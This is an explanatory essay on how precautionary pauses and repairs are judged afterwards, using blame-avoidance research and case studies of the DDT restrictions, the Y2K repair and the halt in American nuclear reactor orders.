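A disaster can make prevention popular, though perhaps not for long. Healy and Malhotra report that in late 2006, a year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed, but their wording can't easily explain such a large drop. If people respond to technological accidents in the same way, support for a pause may be strongest just after an accident and weaken as its drawbacks persist.

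Evidence on whether voters reward protective policies is mixed. Morvan and Paty (2024), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that French voters did not reward mayors for disaster prevention plans, even though the plans limited the damage to local budgets. But Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez (2025), in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, found that a programme in Mexico City that helped households cope with water shortages did raise support for the party in charge. The programme served individual households, so people could notice it at home. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports that a moratorium in California, which stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfire, had no overall effect on support for incumbents. Support rose modestly where few people had lost insurance before, but not where the problem was chronic.

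The evidence therefore suggests that voters do want prevention but that incumbents often gain little from it, probably because voters do not notice it or cannot tell whether it worked. Politicians may make this worse by misjudging the public. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically believe that voters care more about relief than about prevention, and a politician who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain why it is needed. A government that pauses a profitable technology may struggle to win support from both parties.

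### Avoiding blame

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians mainly want to avoid blame rather than claim credit, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Whether this motive favors a pause depends on which losses people would notice. Patients who die because an official delayed a good drug may never learn that it could have saved them, so officials have a reason to be cautious about new technologies even apart from omission bias. Officials have the opposite incentive when people already rely on a technology, such as electricity, because people notice power outages.

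Officials have a reason to defend whatever they chose. Those who paid for the Y2K repair, for example, had little reason to welcome a finding that it had been unnecessary. Officials' opponents have a reason to criticize the choice. Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* explains that politicians are drawn to negative messages because these get more attention. An opposition party therefore gains more by dwelling on the losses a pause caused than by admitting what it may have prevented.

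Weaver lists several ways politicians avoid blame. They keep awkward questions off the agenda, find scapegoats, pass decisions to someone else or join the winning side. They may even give up decision-making power that could earn them credit. A minister might, for example, let a scientific panel decide when a pause should end, or tie the end to a fixed test. Such an exit condition may be good policy, but it also gives the minister someone or something else to blame if the decision goes wrong.

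Leaders who openly shift blame after a crisis can lose public support. In survey experiments in the United States, Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that leaders who accepted responsibility kept more support than those who blamed others. Accepting blame made them look like better leaders, while deflecting it either didn't help them or lowered their support. After the earthquakes in Turkey in February 2023, President Erdoğan said that no one could have prepared for such a disaster. Researchers found that drawing people's attention to this excuse lowered his approval by eight percentage points, and drawing attention to his attempts to blame the opposition lowered it by six.

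However, these experiments measured what people thought of the leader, not whom they held responsible. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Vladimir Putin blamed regional leaders for the economic harm of their restrictions. Russians still criticised him, but they blamed regional authorities more. A politician who blames an earlier government's pause for a shortage could likewise lose some respect but still persuade people that the pause was at fault.

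### Turning a harm into someone's fault

Companies and campaign groups do not face elections, but they too gain or lose from how people explain a harm. In 1989 the political scientist Deborah Stone described how they compete to supply that explanation, which she called a causal story. A misfortune becomes a political problem once people believe that someone could have prevented it. Stone sorted causal stories by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result. This version of her table uses invented remarks about malaria deaths in a country that has stopped using an insecticide.

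| | Intended result | Unintended result |
|---|---|---|
| Guided action | Intentional cause: "They wanted the population to fall." | Inadvertent cause: "They wanted to save birds and forgot about malaria." |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: "They wrote rules that block the spraying money automatically." | Accidental cause: "The rains were heavy and the mosquitoes bred." |

People who want someone to pay for a harm or change course argue that it was not an accident, and the people they accuse argue that it was. Critics of a pause usually allege an inadvertent cause, because few listeners will believe that regulators wanted people to die but many will believe that they were careless. A causal story that people accept also gives authority to whoever offers to fix the problem, so an organisation can gain influence from it as well as sympathy.

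Some groups can spread their account of a pause more easily than others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake, because in the large group everyone can leave the work to others. Manufacturers who lose a product to a pause know what they lost and can share the cost of a campaign, while the people it saved from an accident don't know who they are.

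This does not always favour the critics, because the people who lose most from a pause may be scattered too. In the dispute over DDT, neither children who caught malaria nor birds poisoned by insecticide could represent themselves, and the organisations that spoke for them had interests of their own.

### DDT and the charge against Rachel Carson

DDT is a cheap insecticide that keeps killing mosquitoes for months after it is sprayed on a wall. From the 1940s it saved a great many people from malaria and typhus, and farmers also came to use it heavily. In *Silent Spring* (1962), the American biologist Rachel Carson described how DDT and similar chemicals killed wildlife and accumulated in food chains. She warned that heavy spraying would breed resistant insects, including those that carry disease, but she did not ask for an end to all insecticides. The chemical company Monsanto replied with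 a parody in which insects overran an America without pesticides, telling the lost-benefits story ten years before there was a ban.

In June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT on American crops, effective at the end of that year. He overruled a hearing examiner who had heard months of testimony and recommended that those uses continue. American use had already fallen from nearly 80 million pounds in 1959 to about 13 million in 1971, most of it on cotton. The order still allowed DDT for public health and for export, and an American company kept making it until 1982. The order was closer to a phase-out than a pause, since Ruckelshaus set no date or test for allowing DDT on crops again. It had almost no direct effect on malaria in the United States, which had eliminated the disease about twenty years earlier.

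But by the early 2000s, critics were blaming Carson for millions of malaria deaths abroad. A character in Michael Crichton's novel *State of Fear* (2004) says that banning DDT killed more people than Hitler. In 2007, the centenary of Carson's birth, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, launched a website that blamed the suffering of millions on what it called her false alarm.

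Insecticide makers had little to gain from this campaign, because the patents on DDT had expired long before and newer products earned them more. Opponents of regulation had a broader reason to join it, because people who believed that a famous environmental success had killed millions might distrust other health and environmental rules. The Competitive Enterprise Institute had received money from tobacco and oil companies, which faced such rules. In 2008 the economist John Quiggin and the blogger Tim Lambert argued that the campaign had ties to the tobacco industry. They cited documents showing that Roger Bate, a founder of the pro-DDT group Africa Fighting Malaria, had sought support from the cigarette company Philip Morris for work on malaria. Bate disputed their account of his motives and funding, and the campaign's funding does not show whether its claims were true. But many defenders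 of DDT were malaria researchers who wanted to keep a tool that worked.

Environmental groups had reasons to praise the ban. The Environmental Defense Fund grew out of lawsuits against DDT, and the 1972 order was its first major victory. Supporters of the ban credit it with the recovery of the bald eagle, from fewer than 500 breeding pairs in the mainland United States in 1963 to nearly 10,000 in 2007. They have good evidence, since researchers have shown that a breakdown product of DDT thins birds' eggshells. But legal protection of the eagles and their habitat also helped.

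To blame a malaria death on the restrictions, a critic has to show that they affected the place where the person died, that someone would otherwise have sprayed DDT there, and that DDT still worked on the local mosquitoes and worked better than whatever people used instead. Much of the charge against Carson fails these tests. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955 that relied mainly on DDT, but the campaign left out most of sub-Saharan Africa, where most malaria deaths occur. The organization abandoned worldwide eradication as an immediate goal in 1969, three years before the American ban.

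Sri Lanka cut its malaria cases from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963. It then stopped routine DDT spraying because malaria seemed beaten, and by 1969 it had about half a million cases a year. When spraying resumed, the mosquitoes became increasingly resistant to DDT, and in the 1970s the country switched to another insecticide. India never stopped using DDT against malaria, yet its recorded cases rose from about 100,000 in the mid-1960s to more than 6 million in 1976, as resistance spread and money and supplies ran short. Farmers had contributed to resistance in several countries by spraying DDT on crops, so restricting its use on farms may have kept DDT effective against malaria for longer.

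The strongest case against the restrictions is about what donors and governments did beyond what the law required. Rich countries that had given up DDT were reluctant to pay for it abroad, even for spraying inside houses, and the American aid agency did not clearly change its policy until about 2006. In 2005 a European Union official warned Uganda that using DDT could endanger its food exports. Donald Roberts, an American malaria researcher, and his colleagues reported in 1997 that malaria had increased in South America as countries sprayed fewer houses. In Ecuador, which had increased its use of DDT, the malaria rate fell by about 60%.

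South Africa comes closest to a test, because it stopped using DDT and later resumed. In 1996, partly because of environmental concerns, it switched to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. A mosquito species that DDT had largely driven out then returned, resistant to pyrethroids. Recorded malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000, when several hundred people died. The authorities reintroduced DDT that year, and cases soon fell steeply. Heavy rains and drugs that were becoming less effective contributed to the rise, while better drugs and spraying in neighbouring Mozambique contributed to the fall. Even so, the change of insecticide very probably caused deaths.

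Reluctance to use DDT may have done similar harm in other countries that depended on donors, but no comparable evidence supports a death toll in the millions. People reach such totals by assuming that DDT would have prevented most malaria deaths since 1972.

The harm could have been greater. During negotiations in the late 1990s over a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, some environmental groups wanted a deadline for ending all use of DDT. Several hundred malaria specialists and other scientists objected, and the resulting Stockholm Convention of 2001 lets countries keep using it against disease-carrying insects. Carson's accusers have little reason to mention this exemption, and environmental groups have little reason to mention the deadline some of them wanted.

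## Why do many people remember the Y2K repair as a hoax?

When 1 January 2000 passed quietly, people began arguing within days about whether programmers had averted a disaster or wasted a fortune. Nobody could observe what would have happened if the computers had not been repaired. Researchers studying DDT did have a comparison, because South Africa stopped using it and later went back to it.

### The fault and its repair

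From the 1960s, programmers commonly stored dates as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, because storage was expensive and few expected their programs to be running decades later. Leaving out the century does no harm as long as every date falls in the same one. A computer that subtracts years to find the age of someone born in 1960 gets 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999, but a year later it gets 0 − 60 = −60. Sorting goes wrong too, because 00 comes before 99, and a bank card that expires in 00 seems to have expired in 1900.

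Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes several related faults. The clock chips in many personal computers kept only two digits of the year, so some machines would have gone back to 1980 at midnight. Some programmers had used the year 99 to mark the end of a file. Others knew that century years are not usually leap years but forgot that 2000 was an exception. Thomas led the international Y2K work at Deloitte & Touche, so he saw the repairs first-hand but also has a stake in their reputation.

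Owners had three main ways to fix a system. They could have every year expanded to four digits, which was the most thorough method but required changing the stored data and every connected program. They could keep two digits and add a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant the 2000s and 20 to 99 meant the 1900s. This was cheaper but only postponed the problem. Or they could buy a new system. Repairing a line of code on a large business computer cost $1 to $2 in 1996 and only a few cents by the end of the repair effort, once automated tools had improved, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between countries under United Nations auspices.

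Nobody knows what the Y2K repair cost. Thomas estimates $300 billion to $500 billion worldwide but says the evidence for this is poor. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, lists several rival estimates.

| Area | Estimated cost | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation (IDC), a market research firm |
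| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | About $100 billion | Department of Commerce |

These totals mix different kinds of spending. The Department of Commerce thought some of the money went on computers that organisations would have bought eventually anyway. Some of it bought nothing useful. Thomas recalls suppliers who refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to replace it.

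### From success to hoax

Journalists began asking whether the danger had been real as soon as the date changed. In Nextgov's *Was Y2K doom-and-gloom hype?* (1999), Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, replied that it was too early to say. On 18 January John Koskinen, who had coordinated the work for the White House, told the Office of International Information Programs that the smooth change showed how well people had done the repairs, and did not mean that the problem had been slight. In February the Center complained that national coordinators' main trouble was now "second guessing" by people who had not been involved. The Senate committee subtitled its report "Crisis Averted".

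Smith, in *Y2K*, an article for the tenth anniversary, recalls that much of the reporting in early January 2000 turned from dire warnings to annoyance at having been duped, when one might have expected relief. Young, in *Reflection on Y2K*, notes that some company executives as well as journalists dismissed Y2K as a fuss about nothing. For the twentieth anniversary, defenders of the repair tried to correct the record. Zachary Loeb, who was writing a doctoral dissertation on Y2K, argued in Newsday that the hoax story rested on two misunderstandings: people thought the lack of disasters abroad proved the work needless, and they thought nothing had gone wrong, though there had been hundreds of small failures. An article in The Conversation warned that opponents of climate policy and vaccination were citing Y2K as a reason to distrust experts.

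Few people seem to be persuaded that the Y2K repair prevented serious problems. In January 2024 YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over to choose between two descriptions of Y2K. "An exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources" was chosen by 68%, and "a serious problem which was effectively managed" by 14%, while 18% were unsure. Even among those who remembered being worried at the time, only 25% said it was a serious problem that had been effectively managed.

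The poll is weaker evidence of belief in a hoax than it looks. Calling a problem exaggerated is milder than calling it a hoax, and YouGov offered no option for people who think the problem was serious but the response wasteful. When YouGov asked separately about the level of concern before 2000, 25% said it had been about right, nearly twice as many as chose the favourable description. More people approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled the problem.

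People probably also remember more panic than there was. Only 32% of YouGov's respondents recalled being concerned themselves, but 72% recalled that most other people were. In a Gallup poll from the time, only 36% expected to change their behaviour or take special precautions, which fits what YouGov's respondents said about themselves. An Associated Press survey in December 1999 found that 5% expected major problems. If people now compare the outcome with the end of civilisation, which few of them expected, they will hardly count a billing error or a broken ticket machine as a problem. In 2024, 52% said that Y2K had caused no disruption at all.

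### Quiggin's case against the repair

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) makes the fullest argument that most of the money was wasted. John Quiggin, an Australian economist who also wrote against the campaign to blame Rachel Carson, was publicly sceptical about Y2K in 1999. He does not call Y2K a hoax. He says consultants profited from the fear, but took advantage of a concern that already existed. He also accepts that the work prevented some minor problems and that a few critical systems needed a vigorous effort. For everything else, he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means correcting faults only once they appear, as organisations do with most software errors.

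He begins with the countries that did little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Much of Eastern Europe ignored the problem. A British taskforce advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, and the American and Australian governments planned to evacuate embassy staff from some unprepared countries. None of these countries suffered serious failures.

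Quiggin also thinks people could have predicted this. Many organisations entered their 2000 financial year during 1999, and some programs were already using later dates. The Gartner Group had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, he argued, the best forecast for critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

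The small firms and schools that had not got round to repairs also reopened in January with few problems. The council that advised President Clinton on Y2K explained this by saying that firms do not report faults they can fix quickly. It cited surveys from before the date change in which more than 70% of companies had already had Y2K faults, though the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin took this as an admission that fixing systems only when they failed had worked.

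If the Y2K repair was so wasteful, Quiggin explains, so many sensible organisations did it because they could be blamed only for doing too little. An official who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for the money saved and a great deal of blame if something broke. An official who had everything checked was safe, because people would take a quiet new year as a sign of success. The threat of lawsuits strengthened this incentive, especially in the English-speaking countries, because a company that skipped repairs and then broke down would very likely have lost in court, and nobody sued a company for repairing too much.

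The officials' own account partly supports Quiggin. The International Y2K Cooperation Center wrote that national coordinators leaned towards caution in their public statements because they would have to answer for the results. But officials with such incentives would spend heavily whether the danger was large or small, so the incentives are not evidence of which it was. They also don't explain well which countries spent most. Quiggin says that only English-speaking countries mounted a large official response, but Sweden ranked first of 50 countries in the Center's index, which adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in a country. The Senate Special Committee noted that some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. All three countries relied heavily on computers, and none has an English-style legal system.

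### Was Italy really unprepared?

Italy is the most important comparison case in Quiggin's argument, but it did more about Y2K than he acknowledges. IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999. Thomas quotes a calculation that divides spending by the number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for the number of computers, and gets $97 per line for Italy and about $195 for the United States.

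The United States had started years earlier, so the gap over the whole period was wider. If IDC's American total of $134 billion is right, the United States spent about $780 per line, eight times what Italy spent in 1999. But the cost of repairing a given amount of code had fallen by more than 90% since 1996, so Italy might have repaired just as much code with an eighth of the money. Testing and new equipment may not have become cheaper as quickly.

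Countries that started late also knew where to look for faults. Early on, nobody knew which power stations, lifts or telephone exchanges contained chips that depended on the date, so engineers had to search them all. They found serious risks in only a few situations, and latecomers did not have to repeat the search. The Senate committee added that international companies had repaired their own sites abroad and pressed their host countries to act. Many organisations set their clocks back to an earlier year, which only postponed the fault, or had extra staff ready to run things by hand.

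Quiggin has a good answer to this. If every device needed a detailed check, other people's work could not have replaced it, and if other people's work was enough, Australia should have waited for it too. But somebody had to go first, and the Center says the countries that started early were those that relied most on computers and could not risk waiting. That explains the American effort better than Australia's, which officially cost an estimated A$12 billion. Quiggin suspects that this figure is too high, because the federal government was more thorough than most organisations and its own programme cost only A$544 million.

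Defenders also say that other countries relied less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and he points out that less advanced countries should have had more of the old machines that caused the trouble. Bulgaria, which came last in the Center's index at $2 against Sweden's $318, would have suited his argument better because it had done almost no repair work. But it presumably also had far fewer systems that could fail.

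In the invented example from the first section, one quiet untreated country lowered an observer's belief in the danger from 50% to 17%, on the assumption that a real danger would leave it quiet only 20% of the time. Suppose that patches written elsewhere raise this to 70%. The observer's belief after a quiet outcome is then:

0.5 × 0.70 ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.42

One quiet country therefore lowers belief only from 50% to 42%. Quiggin can point to several, but how much they help his case depends on why they were quiet. If each of five countries had an independent 70% chance of staying quiet, five quiet outcomes would lower belief to 16%. But many of them ran the same products and received the same patches. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that the patches protected all five, so that each stayed quiet 95% of the time, and a one-in-three chance that they protected none. Each country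 still has a 70% chance of staying quiet, but five quiet outcomes now lower belief only to 36%.

### What 1999 and the small firms can tell us

The uneventful months of 1999 are better evidence about some systems than others. Programs that look ahead, such as those that check expiry dates, had to handle dates in 2000 early. These programs failed during the 1990s, and people corrected them as problems appeared. As late as December 1999, a fault in British card machines, which looked four working days ahead, made them reject valid cards, and retailers said it had cost them $5 million in sales. A system that reads only the current date would not fail until midnight on 31 December. In mid-1998, engineers at a Swedish nuclear plant set the clocks in the reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the computers shut the reactor down. Watching those computers in 1999 would not have revealed the fault.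 Many companies had also aimed to finish their repairs by the end of 1998, so some of the systems running in 1999 had already been repaired.

Quiggin thought such cases must be rare in devices with built-in chips, because a chip that depended on the date would already have failed whenever someone changed its battery. He also argued that earlier leap years had caused only trivial errors. Thomas gives a counterexample from 31 December 1996, when the control software at an aluminium plant could not handle the 366th day of a leap year and the resulting shutdown damaged equipment.

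But Quiggin was closer than the alarmists to the truth about how common these faults were. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2% to 3% of built-in chips would fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests had lowered the projection to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. The Center conceded that a "failure" in such equipment often gave managers incorrect information without interrupting service, and that people had too rarely asked what a given failure would do.

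The small firms that waited for systems to fail before fixing them show only how well that approach works for small firms. Most could put up with a wrong date on an invoice for a day, and many ran standard software that the manufacturer had already patched. A bank or a telephone company had far more interconnected programs and far less time to fix them after a failure. In *Y2K*, his article for the 25th anniversary, Quiggin wrote that hardly anyone had changed their mind, but his exchange with readers brought the two sides closer than that suggests. One reader, who had written software for medical laboratories, described faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin agreed that repair had been worthwhile for large organisations with critical systems, but he objected to a policy that had public bodies checking their microwave ovens.

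### Faults that tests found, and one that they missed

The defenders' best evidence comes from tests on unrepaired systems. Peter de Jager, the consultant whose 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" first drew wide attention to the problem, told Smith that organisations spent the money because they tried "00" dates and their systems stopped working. Thomas lists many examples. When Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant forward, the security system would not let anyone in or out. About 10% of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. The British defence ministry found a fault that would have stopped its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing.

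Such tests avoid the problems of comparing countries, but people tend to retell the dramatic results. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates at all. About 4% of those 83 had a fault, which is three or four controllers. Kraft needed to find them because it would have had to stop any production line it could not monitor safely, but most of the checks found no fault.

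One Y2K failure did serious harm at Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England. The hospital used blood tests, an ultrasound scan and a pregnant woman's age to estimate her chance of having a child with Down's syndrome. From 1 January 2000, its software got the women's ages wrong. By the time staff found the error on 23 May, 158 high-risk women had received low-risk results. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome and two had late abortions, according to *An Investigation into Error Detection and Recovery in UK National Health Service* (Chozos, 2009), which drew on the official inquiry's report. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported four such births. Screening only identifies women who should be offered a definitive test, so nobody can say what each woman would have decided with a correct result.

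A nurse at another hospital noticed within two weeks that too few high-risk results were coming back. She then found that the laboratory had rated an older woman low risk, though it should have rated every woman over 35 high risk. She phoned the laboratory at least three times. A technician there asked the colleague who had tested the software for Y2K, and the colleague said everything was fine. A second nurse raised the same concern in the spring, also without success. Staff discovered the fault in May almost by accident, when they corrected two women's dates of birth and saw that the calculated risk did not change. Once someone examined the software, it took 37 minutes to find and fix the bug.

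Both sides can use this case, because it shows that an uncorrected date fault could do harm, and also that a repair programme could miss such a fault and make people less alert to it. Once people knew about the failure, they fixed it very quickly, but the results looked plausible, so it took them nearly five months to find out. The hospital had tested the program before the new year, and its confidence in those tests was one reason staff dismissed the warnings.

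There is good evidence that repairing critical systems prevented real failures, some of them dangerous, and fairly good evidence that much of the remaining work was unnecessary. Nobody knows how the money was split between the two. The technology writer Robert Cringely told Smith that about half of it was probably wasted and that the work was still worth paying for, but he was guessing.

### What an evaluation would have had to record

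Governments wrote a good deal about Y2K afterwards, but they did not settle how much of the repair work had been necessary. Australia's official report ran to 17 pages and did not try to compare costs with benefits. The UK Government's report was titled *Modernising Government in Action: Realising the Benefits of Y2K*. According to *Y2K Lessons Learned*, GAO, the American government's auditor, issued more than 160 reports and testimonies on readiness, but readiness measures how much work people had done rather than how much was necessary. The Senate Special Committee judged that the spending had been justified, based on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999. That evidence may show that the decision was reasonable when Congress and companies made it, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the repairs.

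A useful evaluation would have had to start before the repairs. Engineers would have recorded the result of every test on an unrepaired system, including the unremarkable ones, so that others could work out how common the faults were. Kraft's figures are a small example of such a record. For each fault, engineers would also have noted what it would have stopped, how long it might have gone unnoticed and how long it would have taken to fix. The Sheffield fault took 37 minutes to fix but went unnoticed for nearly five months, and only the delay in noticing it explains the harm.

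To measure what the Y2K repair cost, accountants would have had to separate spending on repairs from spending on computers that organisations were going to replace anyway. To test fairly whether systems could have been fixed only after they failed, organisations could have left some randomly chosen harmless systems alone and compared the cost of the resulting faults with the cost of repairing similar systems in advance. Countries that started late would have needed to record which patches they installed and which clocks they merely set back. Without those records, nobody can tell whether Italy left its systems unfixed or fixed them cheaply.

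Someone would also have had to collect reports of failures after the new year, but companies and governments had no reason to volunteer them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents on the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, the day it published its findings, and the Center planned to close the next day.

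## Who is blamed for the halt in American nuclear construction?

American power companies ordered 42 nuclear reactors in 1973, only 13 from 1975 through 1978, and then none for about three decades. This was a de facto freeze, because neither Congress nor any president told them to stop. Without an official decision to argue about, such as the German parliament's later vote to close that country's reactors, Americans disagree about what caused the halt. They variously blame protesters, regulators, an accident and the cost of the reactors.

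### How the orders dried up

A utility ordered a reactor from a manufacturer, got a construction permit from the government and then, when the reactor was nearly finished, an operating licence. The yearly figures here come from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*.

| Year | Orders | Cancelled orders | Construction permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
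| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 0 |

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators made mistakes. It was the worst accident at an American commercial reactor, but little radiation escaped. People nearby received a smaller dose on average than they get from natural sources in two days, according to *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024).

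Companies kept finishing reactors they had already ordered, and 51 reactors received full-power licences between 1980 and 1996. Existing reactors also ran far more of the time. The country's nuclear output therefore rose from 276 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 780 billion in 2002, without any new orders.

Since 1996 American companies have completed only three reactors. One, in Tennessee, started up in 2016, more than forty years after its construction began. The other two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024. Together they cost about $35 billion for roughly 2,200 megawatts, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* In 2017 two South Carolina utilities abandoned two similar reactors half-built.

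State bans on new reactors cannot explain the halt, because orders had already collapsed when California passed its ban in 1976, and utilities also stopped ordering reactors in states without bans. California's law forbids new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of high-level radioactive waste permanently. The government has never met this exit condition, so the ban is still in force fifty years later. About a dozen other states restricted new reactors in the decades after 1976. Wisconsin lifted its ban in 2016, Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. Illinois allowed small reactors from 2024 and large ones under a law signed in January 2026.

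### Whom people blame

The halt is usually blamed on the accident at Three Mile Island. The Tony Blair Institute stresses that the accident came days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near meltdown, and fuelled protests and closer scrutiny of nuclear power. In a newspaper article after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the British writer Mark Lynas blamed both Three Mile Island and an anti-nuclear movement that he said it had created.

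Others put the turning point seven years later, when a Soviet reactor exploded at Chernobyl. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) argues that fossil fuel companies exploited the fear that followed. It finds that their campaign donations rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, and that members of Congress who received more of this money became more likely to vote against nuclear power. The economist Alex Tabarrok, discussing the research in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), wrote that Chernobyl had ended nuclear construction in the United States.

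President Donald Trump blamed the halt on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, in his May 2025 executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011), the energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman blame the halt mainly on rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand.

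People who want to build reactors again have a reason to blame fear and regulation, since a government can rewrite rules more easily than it can make reactors cheap, while opponents have a reason to blame costs, since that explanation suggests no reform would help. Former regulators also have a reputation to protect. Koomey and Hultman thanked two of them, Peter Bradford and Victor Gilinsky, for discussing the question.

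Some people credit the protesters with preventing accidents. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* argues that they started whatever safety culture the industry had, because activists had to learn enough engineering to find each plant's faults. Reactors did become more reliable after 1979, and no American reactor has melted down since. But Makarin and colleagues point out that the shortage of new reactors led democracies to keep old ones running longer, and older reactors have more accidents. So stricter rules may have made each reactor safer while the freeze made the fleet older and riskier.

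### What the dates can settle

Reactor orders fell before either accident, so neither can explain that fall. Utilities ordered 93% fewer reactors in 1976 than in 1973, and 53 of the 124 cancellations in the table came before 1979. Koomey and Hultman add that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

They think slower growth in demand was one of the most important causes. Americans' electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years, and utilities ordered power stations to match. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth slowed to about 3% a year, a rate at which demand takes 23 years to double. Utilities usually keep 15% to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. They had 35% more in 1975 and between 30% and 41% more every year until 1984. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980, which was especially hard on reactor projects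 because companies borrow heavily for years to build a reactor before they can sell any electricity from it.

The NRC is harder to rule out as a cause by timing alone, because it replaced an earlier regulator in January 1975, the year orders collapsed. But in its first four years it issued 46 construction permits, while utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. It could hardly have approved many reactors after that, since nobody was ordering them.

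A better test came when utilities began applying for licences again in 2007. The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, but companies started building only four and finished two, both at Vogtle. They never started the other ten, largely because natural gas had become cheap. Critics of the NRC can reply that regulatory costs continue after a licence is issued, and that fear of delay may have kept other companies from applying. That may be true, but it would make the NRC one cause of high costs rather than an agency that refused to let anyone build.

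The strongest evidence that Three Mile Island mattered comes from reactors that were already under construction. According to Poberejsky and Gex, utilities cancelled only three reactors during construction before the accident, but 32 between 1980 and 1984. New safety rules required expensive changes to unfinished plants. Koomey and Hultman found that reactors begun in 1973 and 1974, which were well advanced when the rules changed, took much longer to build than earlier ones. High interest rates and surplus capacity affected unfinished reactors at the same time, so nobody can say how many would have been completed without the accident. The decline had already begun before the accident, which probably led to some of the cancellations and made new orders less likely.

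Chernobyl explains even less of the American halt. Makarin and colleagues show that the number of operating reactors stopped rising soon after 1986, but reactors take years to build, so the number can keep rising long after orders stop. Utilities had ordered nothing since 1978 and cancelled only nine reactors from 1986 onwards. Chernobyl could have prevented many more only if utilities had been about to start ordering again.

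### Why reactors became so expensive

In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for more than half of the world's power reactors. Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power. They compared overnight costs, which leave out interest. Among American reactors finished before the Three Mile Island accident, those begun in 1972 cost roughly three times as much per kilowatt as those begun in 1967. Reactors still under construction at the time of the accident often cost far more than that. Costs also rose in France and several other countries that had no comparable accident, but they fell in South Korea.

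Koomey, Hultman and the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler replied in 2017 that overnight costs leave out interest, one of the main penalties of slow construction. They also objected to including early demonstration reactors and to relying on South Korean figures that no one outside the industry had audited. These objections weaken the claim that nuclear power can readily become cheap, but not the finding that American costs were already rising before 1979, which Koomey and Hultman had reported themselves.

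Early prices can also mislead because some were set below cost, so part of the later increase came from the end of these discounts. In 1963 General Electric agreed to build a 650-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million. Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power* describes such offers as loss leaders, on which the company accepted losses to win a market.

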